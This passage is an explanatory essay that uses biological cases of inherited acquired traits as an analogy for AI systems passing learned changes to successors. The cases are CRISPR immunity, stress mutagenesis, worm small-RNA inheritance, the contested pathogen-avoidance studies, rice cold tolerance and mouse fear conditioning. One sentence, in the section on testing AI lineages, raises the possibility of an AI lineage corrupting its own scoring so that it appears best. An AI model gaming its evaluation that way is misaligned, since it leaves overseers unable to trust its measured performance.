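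But Bostrom and Sandberg also give an example that should make developers cautious. A drug that lets people sleep less would be worth taking if sleep only saved energy. Sleep has other functions, though, which scientists understand poorly, so the drug might do harm that nobody has accounted for. Backups likewise address the harm from write-back if it came from errors that someone would notice, but they help much less if the main problem was that animals would pass on habits that seemed good by their own faulty standards.

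Another good reason to think biology's limits don't bind AI is that people want something different from what evolution favors. In Bostrom and Sandberg's comparison, a mediocre technician who could never design a good car might still turn a new BMW into a better rain collector. Natural selection favors whatever leaves descendants, over any length of time, while a company may want a better system next year and not care whether the lineage would survive a thousand versions. If write-back caused a breakdown only after 500 generations, it might vanish from nature but still be useful to a company that started over every ten generations.

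To use this answer, Bostrom and Sandberg say, you should be able to name the effect that made a change bad for survival and judge that you can live with it. If nobody can name the effect, it might be much worse than expected. Write-back has several candidate effects, including inherited damage and inherited bad habits, but there is no agreement on which of them mattered.

The remaining explanation for the rarity of Lamarckian inheritance is that evolution couldn't make it common. Bostrom and Sandberg distinguish three reasons evolution may not have produced a trait. Biology may be unable to build it at all, as with diamond tooth enamel, evolution may be unable to reach it by small steps, or there may not have been enough time.

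Lack of time is a poor explanation here. If a mutation raises fitness by a fraction *s*, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by a factor of about *e*ˢ each generation. To spread from 0.01% of a population to half of it takes about

ln(9,999) / *s*

generations. That is 9,200 generations for an advantage of 0.1%, and only 92 for an advantage of 10%. If a working and very useful form of write-back had ever appeared in a large population and survived its first few generations, it should have spread quickly.

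The other two restrictions fit this argument better, since neither binds a software engineer. Biology may be unable to build a route from proteins back to DNA, and small evolutionary steps can't produce a mechanism that is useless until complete. The human appendix shows how small steps can fail. Losing it altogether would probably have helped our ancestors, but selection couldn't shrink it away gradually because a smaller appendix is more prone to infection.

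Bostrom and Sandberg argue, however, that the obstacle must block the benefit itself, not just one way of getting it. Showing that a body can't translate a stronger muscle into DNA isn't enough, because evolution might have found another way to pass on useful acquired changes. If easier ways exist, we still need to explain why organisms rarely use them. A good explanation would remove one reason to doubt that self-redesign will work, but self-redesign could still fail for other reasons.

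### What the rarity is worth as evidence

How much should the rarity move someone who is unsure? Suppose, purely for illustration, that a person gives a probability of 0.30 to the hypothesis that lineages with write-back are inherently unstable, and 0.70 to the hypothesis that organisms merely lack the machinery. Suppose also that the first hypothesis predicts rarity with a probability of 0.95 and the second with 0.90. Bayes' rule, which says how to revise a probability in light of evidence, gives

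P(unstable | rare) = (0.95 × 0.30) / (0.95 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.70) = 0.285 / 0.915 ≈ 0.31

The person's probability for instability has risen from 30% to 31%. The size of the change depends on how much more likely the evidence is under one hypothesis than the other, and here the ratio is only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. Doubling the odds of instability would take a ratio of 2. Rarity would then have to be less than 50% likely under the missing-machinery hypothesis, which would be strange, since under that hypothesis most organisms are incapable of Lamarckian inheritance.

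The number of species without Lamarckian inheritance adds little evidence for a general limit, because these species inherited the same basic cell machinery from common ancestors and so are not independent trials. If those ancestors lacked a part that Lamarckian inheritance needs, that could explain its absence in nearly all of these species.

Lineages that have the machinery for write-back would be much better evidence than the general rarity of write-back. If write-back is unstable, these lineages should mostly be young and scattered, and some of their relatives should carry broken remains of the genes for it. If the machinery is merely hard to acquire, lineages that acquire it should tend to keep it. Suppose biologists found an old, widespread group that had relied on write-back throughout its history, and that this discovery had a probability of 0.1 if write-back is unstable and 0.6 if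 the machinery is merely hard to acquire. The probability that write-back is unstable would then drop from 31% to about 7%.

Experimenters can also build Lamarckian inheritance into simulations and test it. When de Bruin and colleagues gave their simulated robots a sensor that detected changes in the environment, Lamarckian inheritance regained its benefits even where environments called for conflicting behavior, because the robots could tell when to behave differently. The weakness seems not to be inherent, since one sensor could fix it. Still, a trait can be beneficial for a while before rivals without it displace it, so the simulations don't rule out that Lamarckian inheritance is unstable.

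A more direct test would compare AI lineages with and without write-back over many generations, with equal computing power. Commercial systems can't provide this comparison, because their developers step in whenever something goes wrong. The test would also have to score the lineages on a measure that none of them could edit, because otherwise a lineage that had corrupted its own scoring would appear to be the best.

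## CRISPR and other directed changes to DNA

Some natural lineages can write information acquired during life into the DNA they pass on. The best-known are microbes with CRISPR, an immune system that stores pieces of viral DNA in the cell's own genome. Biologists have measured how often CRISPR stores the wrong DNA, how much those mistakes harm the microbe, and whether lineages with CRISPR keep it.

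### How a cell records an infection

CRISPR occurs in bacteria and in archaea, single-celled organisms that look like bacteria but are only distantly related to them. The system has two parts, usually side by side in the genome. One is the CRISPR array, a row of identical short sequences called repeats, with a different spacer in each gap. *CRISPR* (Koonin, 2019) gives typical lengths of 25 to 35 DNA letters for a repeat and 30 to 40 for a spacer, and an array can have from two to several hundred repeats. The other part is a set of genes for the Cas proteins, which carry out the system's functions.

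When a virus injects its DNA into a bacterium, the proteins Cas1 and Cas2 can take a short piece of that DNA and insert it into the bacterium's CRISPR array, usually at the front. The array therefore lists past infections roughly in order, newest first.

To use the stored piece, the cell copies the array into a long strand of RNA, which proteins cut into short guide RNAs, each with the sequence of one spacer. A guide then joins a Cas protein that can cut DNA. If the same virus or a close relative gets in later, the guide pairs with the matching stretch of viral DNA and the protein cuts it, which stops the infection. When the cell divides, it copies the array along with the rest of its genome, so its descendants are immune to the virus without having been exposed to it.

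Passing on a record of a virus through CRISPR is far easier than passing on a blacksmith's strong arms, because the virus's DNA is already in the form that a genome stores. The cell can insert a piece of it unchanged, and the piece works as a guide because a guide only has to match its target.

The cell has to survive the infection long enough to record it, and many viruses kill quickly. Some viruses, however, can lie dormant in a cell instead of killing it. Keith, Snyder and colleagues found in 2025 that *Streptococcus pyogenes*, the bacterium that causes strep throat, acquired spacers at a much higher rate when the virus went dormant. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *New Study Sheds Light on How Bacteria ‘Vaccinate’ Themselves with Genetic Material* (2025) compares the process to vaccination with a weakened virus.

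### Telling foreign DNA from the cell's own

Cas1 and Cas2 can also pick up the cell's own DNA. A spacer from the chromosome directs the cutting protein to the chromosome, and bacteria often die because they can't repair the resulting break (Wimmer and Beisel, 2020, *CRISPR-Cas Systems and the Paradox of Self-Targeting Spacers*).

Even a good spacer poses a risk, because the copy in the array perfectly matches the guide made from it. Most CRISPR systems avoid cutting the array by cutting only where a particular motif of two to four letters sits next to the match, and the repeats lack this motif. This requirement can't protect the rest of the chromosome, because the motif is common there too. A three-letter motif occurs by chance about once in every 64 (4³) letters, so a virus with 50,000 letters has about 800 copies of it and a chromosome with 4.6 million letters has about 72,000.

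Few of the spacers found in nature match the cell's own DNA. In a 2010 survey of 330 genomes that Wimmer and Beisel describe, only 0.4% of spacers did, although 18% of the genomes had at least one. The machinery may avoid host DNA, or it may take up DNA indiscriminately and kill the cells that took up the wrong piece. A survey of living cells can't distinguish the two because it includes only survivors. Luria and Delbrück faced a similar ambiguity with a single plate of resistant colonies. With CRISPR, researchers can resolve it by disabling the cutting, so that a wrong spacer does no harm, and then checking what the cells store.

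Koonin and Wolf reviewed two experiments of this kind in 2016, and the results were nearly opposite.

The first used the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, which has type I-E CRISPR. In *CRISPR adaptation biases explain preference for acquisition of foreign DNA*, Levy, Goren and colleagues (2015) took a strain with an array but no *cas* genes and supplied Cas1 and Cas2 on a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that copies itself inside the cell. The plasmid also served as the foreign DNA. When the cells made only a little Cas1 and Cas2, 1.8% of the new spacers came from the chromosome, although it made up well over 90% of the DNA in the cell. Adjusted for the amounts of DNA present, the cells took spacers from the plasmid 100 to 1,000 times more often than expected by chance.

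Levy and colleagues traced this preference to the way cells copy and repair DNA. When copying stalls, the DNA often breaks at that point, and a repair complex called RecBCD breaks down the exposed end into fragments that supply material for spacers. Most stalls happen on plasmids, because a chromosome has only two active copying sites during a round of copying, while each of the 20 to 40 plasmids in the cell has its own. The chromosome also contains many copies of an eight-letter sequence that stops RecBCD from breaking down more DNA. A drug that blocks DNA copying reduced the share of arrays with a new spacer from 37% to 0.14%. Disabling parts of RecBCD raised the chromosome's share of new spacers from 1.8% to between 12% and 22%.

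The CRISPR system in *E. coli* is more likely to capture DNA that is copying itself a lot, as parasites usually do, but it has no direct test for foreign DNA.

The second experiment used *Streptococcus thermophilus*, a bacterium found in yogurt, which has a type II-A system. When its cutting protein, Cas9, worked normally, 68% of new spacers came from a plasmid. When the cutting was disabled, only 4% did, which is about what random sampling of the cell's DNA would give, according to Wimmer and Beisel. The machinery had stored mostly host DNA in both cases, but when Cas9 worked, the cells with those spacers died before they could be counted.

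Koonin and Wolf call this system extremely wasteful, but a population can survive the waste if its cells rarely store anything. Suppose one cell in a million acquires a spacer, and 96% of these spacers come from the cell's own DNA and the rest from a virus. In a population of a billion, 1,000 cells acquire a spacer, of which 960 die and 40 become immune. If the virus then kills all the other cells, the 40 can repopulate. If half of all cells acquired a spacer, the same error rate would kill 48% of the population. A lineage can therefore survive write-back that is usually wrong, if it happens rarely and each mistake kills only one cell among very many.

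### What later experiments found

Later work has blurred the contrast between the two systems.

Braithwaite, Cannon and colleagues (2025), in *Single-colony resolution of CRISPR–Cas adaptation in E. coli*, engineered *E. coli* so that cells that gained a spacer formed blue spots in their colonies. In liquid, 64% of new spacers came from the plasmid, but on a solid surface only 9% did, close to what random sampling would give. Changing the amount of Cas1 and Cas2 didn't restore the preference for plasmid DNA. The team suspects that slower growth in a crowded colony leaves more chromosome fragments in the cells. They made only a few measurements and used a plasmid instead of a virus. But *E. coli* often lives on surfaces in nature, so the strong preference in the earlier experiment may be partly due to growing the cells in shaken flasks.

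Type II-A systems acquire spacers less randomly than it once seemed. When a virus attacks, they take most of their spacers from the free end of the viral DNA as it enters the cell, according to *CRISPR-Cas in Streptococcus pyogenes*. A plasmid is a ring with no free end, so an experiment with plasmids would not show this bias.

In Type I systems, a cell that already has a spacer matching the invader, even imperfectly, takes up further spacers from the same DNA much faster. *Interference-driven spacer acquisition is dominant over naive and primed adaptation* (2016) measured this uptake in one system as more than 500 times as efficient as first-time uptake. The faster uptake helps against a virus that has mutated to escape an old spacer. Because most surviving spacers match parasites, past selection also steers later uptake toward parasites.

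Results also differ between species. *Protospacer-Adjacent Motif Specificity during Clostridioides difficile Type I-B CRISPR-Cas Interference and Adaptation* (2021) found that the gut pathogen *C. difficile* took most of its new spacers from a plasmid, whereas earlier work on the archaeon *Pyrococcus furiosus* had found that most came from the chromosome.

### Whether CRISPR is Lamarckian

In 2009 Koonin and Wolf presented CRISPR as the prime example of a genuine Lamarckian mechanism. A virus causes a change at a specific place in the cell's genome, and the change protects the cell against that same virus. By 2016 they thought that whether CRISPR was Lamarckian depended on the type of system. *E. coli*'s system still qualified, because most of what it stored was useful from the start. The *S. thermophilus* system looked closer to ordinary Darwinian evolution, in which changes are nearly random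 and selection determines which ones persist. They concluded that the two modes are ends of a continuum. A referee, Martijn Huynen, objected to a sentence in the draft saying that the modes are not fundamentally distinct, and Koonin and Wolf removed it but kept the continuum.

Wideman, Inkpen and colleagues (2019), in *Mutationism, not Lamarckism, captures the novelty of CRISPR–Cas*, accept that CRISPR is unusual but prefer to call it directed mutation. In their view, it challenges the twentieth-century assumption that mutations occur regardless of whether they would help. This dispute is about mutation, and Lamarck's ideas about habits and organs add nothing to it. They propose their own continuum, from copying errors, through mutations that favor certain sites, to genetic engineering by humans. In general, the more directed a mutation is, the more likely it is to be beneficial.

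Pradeu (2019) summarizes other replies in *Philosophy of CRISPR-Cas*. Woolley and colleagues rejected the Lamarckian label, partly because people associate Lamarckism with evolution toward a goal, and CRISPR has no goal. They saw more potential for truly non-Darwinian evolution in people using CRISPR to edit genes. Eva Jablonka accepted the label and wanted to extend it to other processes.

The disagreement is mostly about words, since both sides agree that uptake is biased to some extent. The size of the bias matters more for explaining why Lamarckian inheritance is rare. If CRISPR worked only when uptake was strongly directed, write-back would need a good filter before it could evolve. The *S. thermophilus* experiment suggests that a poor filter can be enough when selection is very strong and cells are plentiful.

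### How common CRISPR is, and what it costs

Nearly all archaea carry CRISPR, but only some bacteria do. Koonin says about 30% of sequenced bacterial genomes have it. *Primed CRISPR-Cas Adaptation and Impaired Phage Adsorption in Streptococcus mutans* (2021) gives 40–45% of bacterial species, and *Cas9 interaction with the tracrRNA nexus modulates the repression of type II-A* (2024) gives about 50% of bacterial genomes and 90% of archaeal ones. The figures depend on which microbes people have sequenced and whether they count genomes or species.

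Bacterial lineages often lose CRISPR and sometimes acquire it again from other microbes. Koonin infers from the frequent losses that CRISPR has substantial drawbacks, and identifies two main ones. One is that cells die when they store pieces of their own DNA as CRISPR targets. The other is that CRISPR destroys useful foreign DNA as well as harmful DNA. A bacterium that cuts up every plasmid of a certain type can't gain the antibiotic resistance genes those plasmids might carry. Models suggest that the benefits of immunity outweigh these drawbacks only when the parasites are moderately diverse.

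Spacers don't last long either. Even closely related microbes seldom share them, and Koonin and Wolf infer that a spacer decays soon after its virus stops appearing, since a single mutation can make it useless.

Bacteria partly fit the pattern expected if CRISPR is evolutionarily unstable, because carriers are scattered and some of their relatives have remnants of the system. The *E. coli* strain that Levy and colleagues used has an array but no *cas* genes, which looks like the remnant of a lost system. In K-12, another common laboratory strain, the system is present but silent under standard conditions. Archaea don't fit the pattern, because nearly all of them have kept CRISPR. The losses in bacteria are also only weak evidence that write-back is hazardous in general. One of CRISPR's two main disadvantages is that it blocks useful genes by destroying foreign DNA, which would not affect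 a lineage that used write-back for something else.

### Mutation under stress

In 1988 John Cairns and colleagues reported an experiment in which bacteria faced starvation, a slower threat than the virus in the fluctuation test. They put *E. coli* with a broken gene for digesting the sugar lactose on plates where lactose was the only food. The cells couldn't grow, but they stayed alive for a while. Mutations that repaired the gene became much more common, and Cairns suggested that lactose was causing mutations specifically in that gene.

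That would have been remarkable, because the cell would have had to connect a food it couldn't use with the faulty DNA responsible. Later experiments, some by Cairns himself with Patricia Foster, showed that it didn't happen. Starvation was raising the mutation rate in other genes too, and the repaired cells stood out because only they could grow.

But part of the claim held up. According to Koonin and Wolf, the stress did cause the mutations, whereas those in Luria and Delbrück's cultures had arisen beforehand. Under stress, *E. coli* switches from an accurate method of repairing broken DNA to an error-prone one. In a study of hundreds of wild strains, more than 80% mutated faster in aging colonies. The mutations cluster around the breaks, which may allow several useful changes to occur close together while sparing the rest of the genome.

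Koonin and Wolf call this "quasi-Lamarckian" because the environment triggers the changes, and some of them help against the stress, but the environment doesn't determine which changes occur. They consider the response an adaptation, since cells regulate it so elaborately. One of their referees, Juergen Brosius, thought it crude machinery at best and hardly directed. Either way, the cell raises its mutation rate without steering mutations toward useful ones. A higher rate makes more sense for a starving cell than for a thriving one, because it has less to lose.

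### Genes from other species

Microbes also acquire whole genes from their neighbors, a process called horizontal gene transfer. The DNA may arrive in a virus or on a plasmid, or the cell may absorb it from its surroundings. Koonin and Wolf (2012), in *Evolution of microbes and viruses*, report that about 20% of the genes in some heat-loving bacteria came from archaea. They also report that inheritance from parent to offspring accounts for about two-thirds of the evolutionary signal in roughly 100 genes that nearly all microbes have, while horizontal transfer accounts for about two-thirds in the other genes they compared.

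Koonin and Wolf consider some of these cases Lamarckian. A bacterium exposed to an antibiotic may survive only by acquiring a resistance gene, and such genes are common where antibiotics are common. Some antibiotics also trigger the stress response that mobilizes pieces of DNA carrying resistance genes. In most cases, though, bacteria take up genes indiscriminately, and selection determines which ones remain.

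A gene acquired from another organism has already worked there, so it is more likely to help than a random mutation. But it arose through ordinary mutation and selection in the other lineage, not through anything the recipient learned. Horizontal transfer shows that lineages can take in large amounts of outside information and persist for billions of years, but it is weaker evidence about whether they can benefit from their own experience.

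### What the clearest cases have in common

Animals have a system much like CRISPR in their germline. Transposons are stretches of DNA that copy themselves around the genome and can break genes when they land. Fragments of them build up in certain clusters of the genome, and the cell uses those fragments to make small RNAs, called piRNAs, that silence matching transposons elsewhere. Koonin and Wolf find it striking that the germline, which blocks some other forms of Lamarckian inheritance, evolved a Lamarckian system of its own. Antibody genes also change in a targeted way during an animal's life, but this happens in body cells, so its offspring don't inherit the changes.

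CRISPR and the piRNA system both defend against parasitic DNA. Because this threat is made of the same material as the heritable record, its sequence can be copied directly into that record, which isn't possible with cold, hunger or predators. Both systems also keep their records in particular places, the CRISPR array and the piRNA clusters, so a new entry is unlikely to land in the middle of a gene the organism needs. A bad spacer (an entry in the CRISPR array) can still kill a cell, but only through how the cell uses it.

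Both depend on elaborate machinery that had to evolve first. Selection works on any molecule that copies itself with occasional errors, but storing a spacer takes proteins that cut DNA, insert the piece and repair the gap. Koonin argues that such mechanisms evolved alongside DNA repair or from it, which would help explain why they are few and specialized.

CRISPR adds spacers to its array, but it doesn't direct changes to the *cas* genes that do the adding. Those genes change by ordinary mutation, selection and gene transfer. CRISPR resembles an AI agent that saves notes about past attacks but can't edit the program that writes and reads them.

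## Epigenetic inheritance in worms, plants and mammals

CRISPR changes a microbe's DNA sequence, but worms, plants and perhaps mammals can also pass on changes in gene activity that leave the sequence the same. Biologists call this epigenetic inheritance. Nearly every cell in a body carries the same genes, and chemical marks and small RNA molecules help determine which of them are active. If eggs or sperm carry some of these marks or molecules, offspring can inherit a parent's response to cold or disease without any mutation. Epigenetic inheritance can turn existing genes up or down, but it can't create new ones.

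### Methylation and small RNAs

The best-known mark is DNA methylation, in which an enzyme attaches a methyl group (one carbon and three hydrogen atoms) to a DNA letter, usually a C. Methylation near the start of a gene tends to keep the gene inactive. Many methylated Cs sit next to a G, and because C pairs with G, the opposite strand also has a C there that can carry the mark. When a cell copies its DNA, each copy gets one old strand with the mark and one new strand without it. A maintenance enzyme finds these half-marked sites and marks the new strand. The mark can therefore survive many cell divisions and reach the offspring if nothing removes it from the eggs or sperm.

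Small RNAs are some 20 to 30 letters long and match part of a gene's sequence. To use a gene, a cell first copies it into messenger RNA. A small RNA, held by a protein, pairs with that copy and silences the gene. This route matters most in *C. elegans*, a roundworm about a millimeter long, because its DNA has no methylation on Cs, as *Histone Methylation and Memory of Environmental Stress* notes. A worm lays about 250 eggs, so a fixed supply of small RNAs would be diluted by a factor of 250⁴, or about 3.9 billion, in four generations. Worm enzymes prevent this by making new small RNAs in each generation, using the target gene's messenger RNA as a template.

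### Inheritance or direct exposure

An effect in the offspring doesn't prove inheritance, because the offspring may have been exposed themselves. A toxin that a pregnant mouse breathes in can also reach the fetus, which already contains the germ cells that will produce the grandchildren, so a single exposure can directly affect all three generations.

Biologists call the offspring of the exposed parent F1, the grandchildren F2, and so on. If the exposure happens during pregnancy, F3 is the first generation the toxin could not have reached directly. If a male is exposed, or a female before she conceives, the first such generation is F2.

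Worm researchers often treat F2 as the first real test. This is a little lenient if the mother was carrying fertilized eggs, since an embryo may already contain the cell that will produce its own eggs and sperm. By the stricter count, the effect must also appear in F3.

### How long small-RNA inheritance lasts

Oded Rechavi's group at Tel Aviv University has studied how long worms inherit small RNAs and what ends this inheritance. In its standard experiment, the worms carry an added gene that makes their germline glow green. The researchers feed them bacteria that produce double-stranded RNA matching this gene. The worms turn this RNA into small RNAs that silence the gene, and the glow disappears. Their descendants never eat the RNA, but they typically stay dark for three to five generations.

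Houri-Ze’evi, Korem and colleagues (2016) found in *A Tunable Mechanism Determines the Duration of the Transgenerational Small RNA Inheritance* that dilution can't be the only reason the effect ends. When they gave the F1 worms a second double-stranded RNA, unrelated to the green gene, the green gene stayed silent for longer. All 11 of the unrelated RNAs they compared did this, even though none of them could replace the molecules lost to dilution. The worms seem to control how long the effect lasts through a feedback loop, in which small RNAs help regulate the genes that produce and pass on small RNAs.

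The duration also varies greatly between genetically identical worms. Houri-Zeevi, Korem Kohanim and colleagues (2020), in *Three Rules Explain Transgenerational Small RNA Inheritance in C. elegans*, followed lineages totaling more than 20,000 worms. Silencing continued in 46.5% of cases from the first generation to the second, in 80.5% from the second to the third, and in at least 92.6% at each step after that. A lineage that keeps the effect for a few generations is therefore likely to continue keeping it. In earlier experiments, researchers kept the effect going for more than 80 generations by breeding only from worms that still silenced the gene.

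Stress can weaken inherited silencing in worms. *Stress resets ancestral heritable small RNA responses* (Houri-Zeevi, Teichman and colleagues, 2021) reports that exposing F1 worms to two hours of heat, 48 hours of high solute concentration or six days of starvation weakened the silencing, which stayed weaker in later, unstressed generations. Moving worms from stressful conditions to comfortable ones did not have this effect. The paper suggests that resetting protects worms from responses that suited their ancestors' conditions but not their own.

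If that is right, it supports the explanation that lasting Lamarckian inheritance is rare because it does more harm than good. The direct evidence of harm is narrower. Mutant worms that can't limit the build-up of inherited small RNAs become sterile, which shows that the machinery is dangerous without limits. But the sterility may come from silencing genes the worms need to reproduce, rather than from outdated information about the environment. Silencing an artificial green gene neither helps nor harms a worm.

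### The dispute over learned avoidance

The most prominent claim that worms pass on something useful comes from Coleen Murphy's laboratory at Princeton. PA14, a strain of the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, kills *C. elegans* within days. Yet worms that have never met it prefer it to OP50, the strain of *E. coli* that laboratories feed them. Moore, Kaletsky and Murphy (2019), in *Piwi/PRG-1 Argonaute and TGF-β mediate Transgenerational Learned Pathogenic Avoidance*, kept worms on PA14 for 24 hours and then placed them between a spot of each bacterium. They scored the result with a choice index:

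(worms on OP50 − worms on PA14) / total worms

The index runs from −1, if every worm chooses PA14, to +1, if every worm chooses OP50. Trained worms avoided PA14, and so did four generations of descendants that had never encountered it. The fifth generation preferred it again. Either parent could pass on the avoidance, so it did not depend on something the mother put in the egg.

Murphy's group proposes that the inherited avoidance begins with P11, a small RNA that PA14 makes. P11 contains a 17-letter stretch that exactly matches part of a worm gene, *maco-1*. Worms that eat P11 turn *maco-1* down, and this raises the activity of another gene, *daf-7*, in a pair of sensory neurons. *Molecular requirements for C. elegans transgenerational epigenetic inheritance of pathogen avoidance* (Kaletsky, Moore and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, reports that *E. coli* engineered to make P11 produced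 the same inherited avoidance without making the worms sick. In this mechanism, as in CRISPR, the threat supplies a sequence that the recipient can use directly, so the worm doesn't need to translate a memory into RNA. The need for a matching sequence may explain why worms in the 2019 study learned to avoid another harmful bacterium, *Serratia marcescens*, but did not pass the avoidance on.

Craig Hunter's laboratory at Harvard hoped to study the mechanism further, but couldn't reliably reproduce the effect beyond F1. Gainey, Shubin and Hunter (2025), in *Reported transgenerational responses to Pseudomonas aeruginosa in Caenorhabditis elegans are not robust*, used the choice test and a strain of worms that glow more brightly when *daf-7* is more active. In 21 experiments with the glowing worms, F1 worms were always brighter when their parents had been trained. F2 worms were brighter in only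 four, all at 25°C, where F2 groups could differ in either direction. The team also tried PA14 from three laboratories, including Murphy's, and tested the worms in light and in darkness.

The choice tests from the three laboratories that have now looked for avoidance in F2 came out as follows.

| Study | How it held worms in place for counting | Avoidance in F1 | Avoidance in F2 | Later generations |
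|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore and colleagues | Sodium azide, which paralyzes worms on arrival | Yes | Yes | Yes in F3 and F4, no in F5 |
| Gainey and colleagues | Chilling after the test in five experiments, azide in four | In 3 of 8 experiments | In 1 of 9 experiments | Not tested |
| Akinosho, Alexander and colleagues (2025) | Sodium azide | Yes, over four pooled trials | Yes, over four pooled trials | Not tested |

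Murphy's group blamed the lack of azide in many of Hunter's choice tests. Without azide, a worm can visit PA14, learn that it is harmful and leave before the hour-long test ends. When Kaletsky and colleagues left out the azide, untrained worms had a choice index of about 0.4, as though they already avoided PA14, which makes inherited avoidance hard to detect. Untrained worms in Hunter's laboratory often lacked the usual attraction to PA14, so this is a serious objection. But none of Hunter's four experiments with azide showed avoidance in F2, and leaving out azide can't affect measurements of how brightly worms glow.

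The other proposed cause is too little P11. PA14 makes 6.8 times as much P11 on plates at 25°C as it does on plates at 15°C, and 13.7 times as much as it does in liquid. Hunter's group never measured P11, but it grew the bacteria on its training plates at 25°C for two days, as Murphy's group does. It also argued that P11 must have been present because its F1 worms avoided PA14. Murphy's group replied that F1 worms can avoid PA14 for other reasons.

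Hunter's negative result also has weaknesses. The choice test detected avoidance by F1 worms in only three of eight experiments, so it could easily have missed a weaker effect in F2. A referee of the paper by Gainey and colleagues complained that they had tried many of the altered conditions only once or twice.

Akinosho and colleagues at Illinois State University ran the independent test, reported in *Independent validation of transgenerational inheritance of learned pathogen avoidance in Caenorhabditis elegans*. They ran 38 choice tests on untrained worms, 38 on trained worms, 19 on F1 and 43 on F2, with an average of 62 worms per test. Untrained worms had an index of about −0.4, and both F1 and F2 scored significantly higher. But they compared every generation with the same untrained group, not with untrained worms of the same generation. This matters because the choice test is very sensitive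 to growing conditions. Hunter's group found that a single day on a richer food plate could shift worms' choices by more than the inherited effect.

In *Twists and turns in the story of learned avoidance*, a commentary on the dispute, MacNeil (2025) calls the Illinois result an important validation but doubts that azide alone explains the disagreement. The evidence for avoidance in F1 now looks secure. Avoidance in F2 is probably real but hard to reproduce, and the evidence for F3 and F4 still comes from Murphy's laboratory.

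### Cold tolerance in rice

A longer-lasting case comes from rice. The crop spread north from the tropics, and cold while its pollen is forming can leave it with few seeds. Song, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Inheritance of acquired adaptive cold tolerance in rice through DNA methylation*, chilled a cold-sensitive variety at this stage. They grew the next generation from the seed heads that had set the most seed despite the cold, and repeated this for three rounds of cold in all.

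The researchers then crossed the treated plants with untreated plants of the same strain, using the treated plants as mothers in some crosses and fathers in others. Plantae's *Transgenerational epigenetic cold tolerance in rice* reports that all the offspring tolerated cold and that the trait remained stable for five generations without further cold. Because fathers could also pass on the trait, extra nutrients in the mother's seeds can't explain it.

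The tolerant plants had lost methylation in the stretch of DNA that controls a gene the team named *ACT1*. A protein called Dof1 binds to this stretch more readily when it is unmethylated and keeps *ACT1* active in the cold. The review *Epigenetic Control of Cold Stress Tolerance in Plants* reports that southern rice varieties also have more methylation there than northern ones. But *Molecular mechanisms of plant freezing tolerance* reports that the marks cold leaves on plants usually disappear once the plant recovers, and that claims of partial inheritance in wheat still need rigorous confirmation.

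The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Researchers Unveil Epigenetic Mechanism of Cold Adaptation in Rice* (2025) presents the work as evidence for Lamarckism. The adaptation is Lamarckian if cold specifically caused the useful change, but not if cold caused many changes and selection favored the useful one.

Some evidence supports a direct effect. Song told the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2025) that cold reduces the activity of MET1b, an enzyme that maintains methylation, and that repeated cold probably strengthens the effect at *ACT1*. But a maintenance enzyme works at many places in the genome, so reducing its activity should remove marks widely, including at genes unrelated to cold. By breeding from the best seed heads each time, the researchers would then have kept the plants that happened to lose the right marks. Cold would have increased the variation without directing it, much as starvation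 raises the mutation rate in *E. coli*.

An experiment like Luria and Delbrück's could distinguish between the two possibilities. Researchers would chill many lines descended from one plant and take the same number of seeds from every seed head, regardless of quality. If cold targets *ACT1*, most lines should lose methylation there. If the losses are random, only a few lines should lose it there, and the others should lose marks elsewhere. The rice study shows that an acquired mark can be useful and last, but because its procedure included selection, it doesn't show how the useful mark arose.

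The worm experiments have the same problem, but it is less serious. *Nongenetic inheritance and multigenerational plasticity in the nematode C. elegans* (Baugh and Day, 2020) points out that training on PA14 killed only about 5% of the parents, too few for the deaths to explain much. But the training also reduces how many eggs the survivors produce, and the paper does not rule out selection through differences in fertility. However, the trained parents change their own behavior within a day, which selection between generations can't explain.

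### Two rounds of erasure in mammals

Mammals remove most methylation twice in each generation. Soon after fertilization, the embryo removes most of the methylation it received from the egg and sperm, then adds new marks. Later, the cells that will become the embryo's own eggs or sperm lose nearly all their methylation and acquire a new pattern suited to an egg or a sperm. A few sites escape erasure, including some transposons. A parent's experience could reach the grandchildren through methylation only if the mark were at such a site or something else restored it after each erasure.

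This is why a 2013 mouse study by Brian Dias and Kerry Ressler, then at Emory University, drew so much attention. They gave male mice mild electric shocks while the mice smelled acetophenone, which has a sweet, almond-like odor, and later bred them. The offspring and grandchildren had never smelled acetophenone, but they startled more strongly when it was present and had more of the nose cells that detect it. Because the fathers were the ones trained, the grandchildren (F2) were already beyond direct exposure. *Chemosensory Ability and Sensitivity in Health and Disease* describes the proposed explanation, which is that the sperm of both the trained fathers and their sons had less methylation at the gene for the receptor that acetophenone activates.

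It is hard to see how a missing methylation mark could be inherited, because once an embryo has stripped the marks from that gene, the gene looks the same whether or not the father was trained. Some other signal, perhaps small RNAs in the sperm, would have to stop the embryo's cells from methylating the gene normally when they lay down new marks. It is also unclear how learning to fear one odor could change the right gene's marks in the sperm.

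In 2014, the psychologist Gregory Francis argued on statistical grounds that the experiments had succeeded too often. With modest numbers of animals, even a real effect should sometimes miss the threshold for statistical significance. If ten independent experiments each have a 70% chance of reaching it, the chance that all ten do is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. An unbroken run of successes therefore suggests that some failures went unreported, or that choices in the analysis favored positive results. This makes the published results weaker evidence than they appear, though it doesn't show that the effect is false.

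Liff, Ayman and colleagues (2026) later supported part of the finding in *Fear conditioning biases olfactory sensory neuron frequencies across generations*. The offspring of mice trained to fear an odor had more nose cells for detecting it, but they did not inherit the avoidance behavior that would have made the extra cells useful.

### Inherited, lasting and useful

Researchers need separate tests to show that offspring inherit an epigenetic mark, that the mark lasts, and that it helps them, but reports often treat evidence of the first as evidence of all three. To show inheritance, researchers must compare the offspring with those of untreated parents and follow enough generations to rule out direct exposure. To show that the mark lasts, they must follow it after the original conditions have gone. Rechavi's worms clearly inherit the effect, but it usually fades within about five generations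 unless someone selects for it.

Showing that a mark is adaptive is harder, because researchers have to compare survival or breeding with and without it in the conditions that descendants meet. Moore and colleagues reported that the offspring of trained worms survived better by avoiding PA14. In the wild, though, about a third of the bacteria around *C. elegans* are *Pseudomonas* species, and some are good food, so a worm that inherits too broad an aversion could go hungry. The length of the mother's exposure can also reverse the response. *Inheritance of Stress Responses via Small Non-Coding RNAs in Invertebrates and Mammals* reports that mothers that spent four hours on PA14 had young that were more attracted to it, while mothers that spent eight hours had young that avoided it. Even inherited protection that works can also do harm, as the title of *Intergenerational adaptations to stress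 are evolutionarily conserved, stress-specific, and have deleterious trade-offs* indicates.

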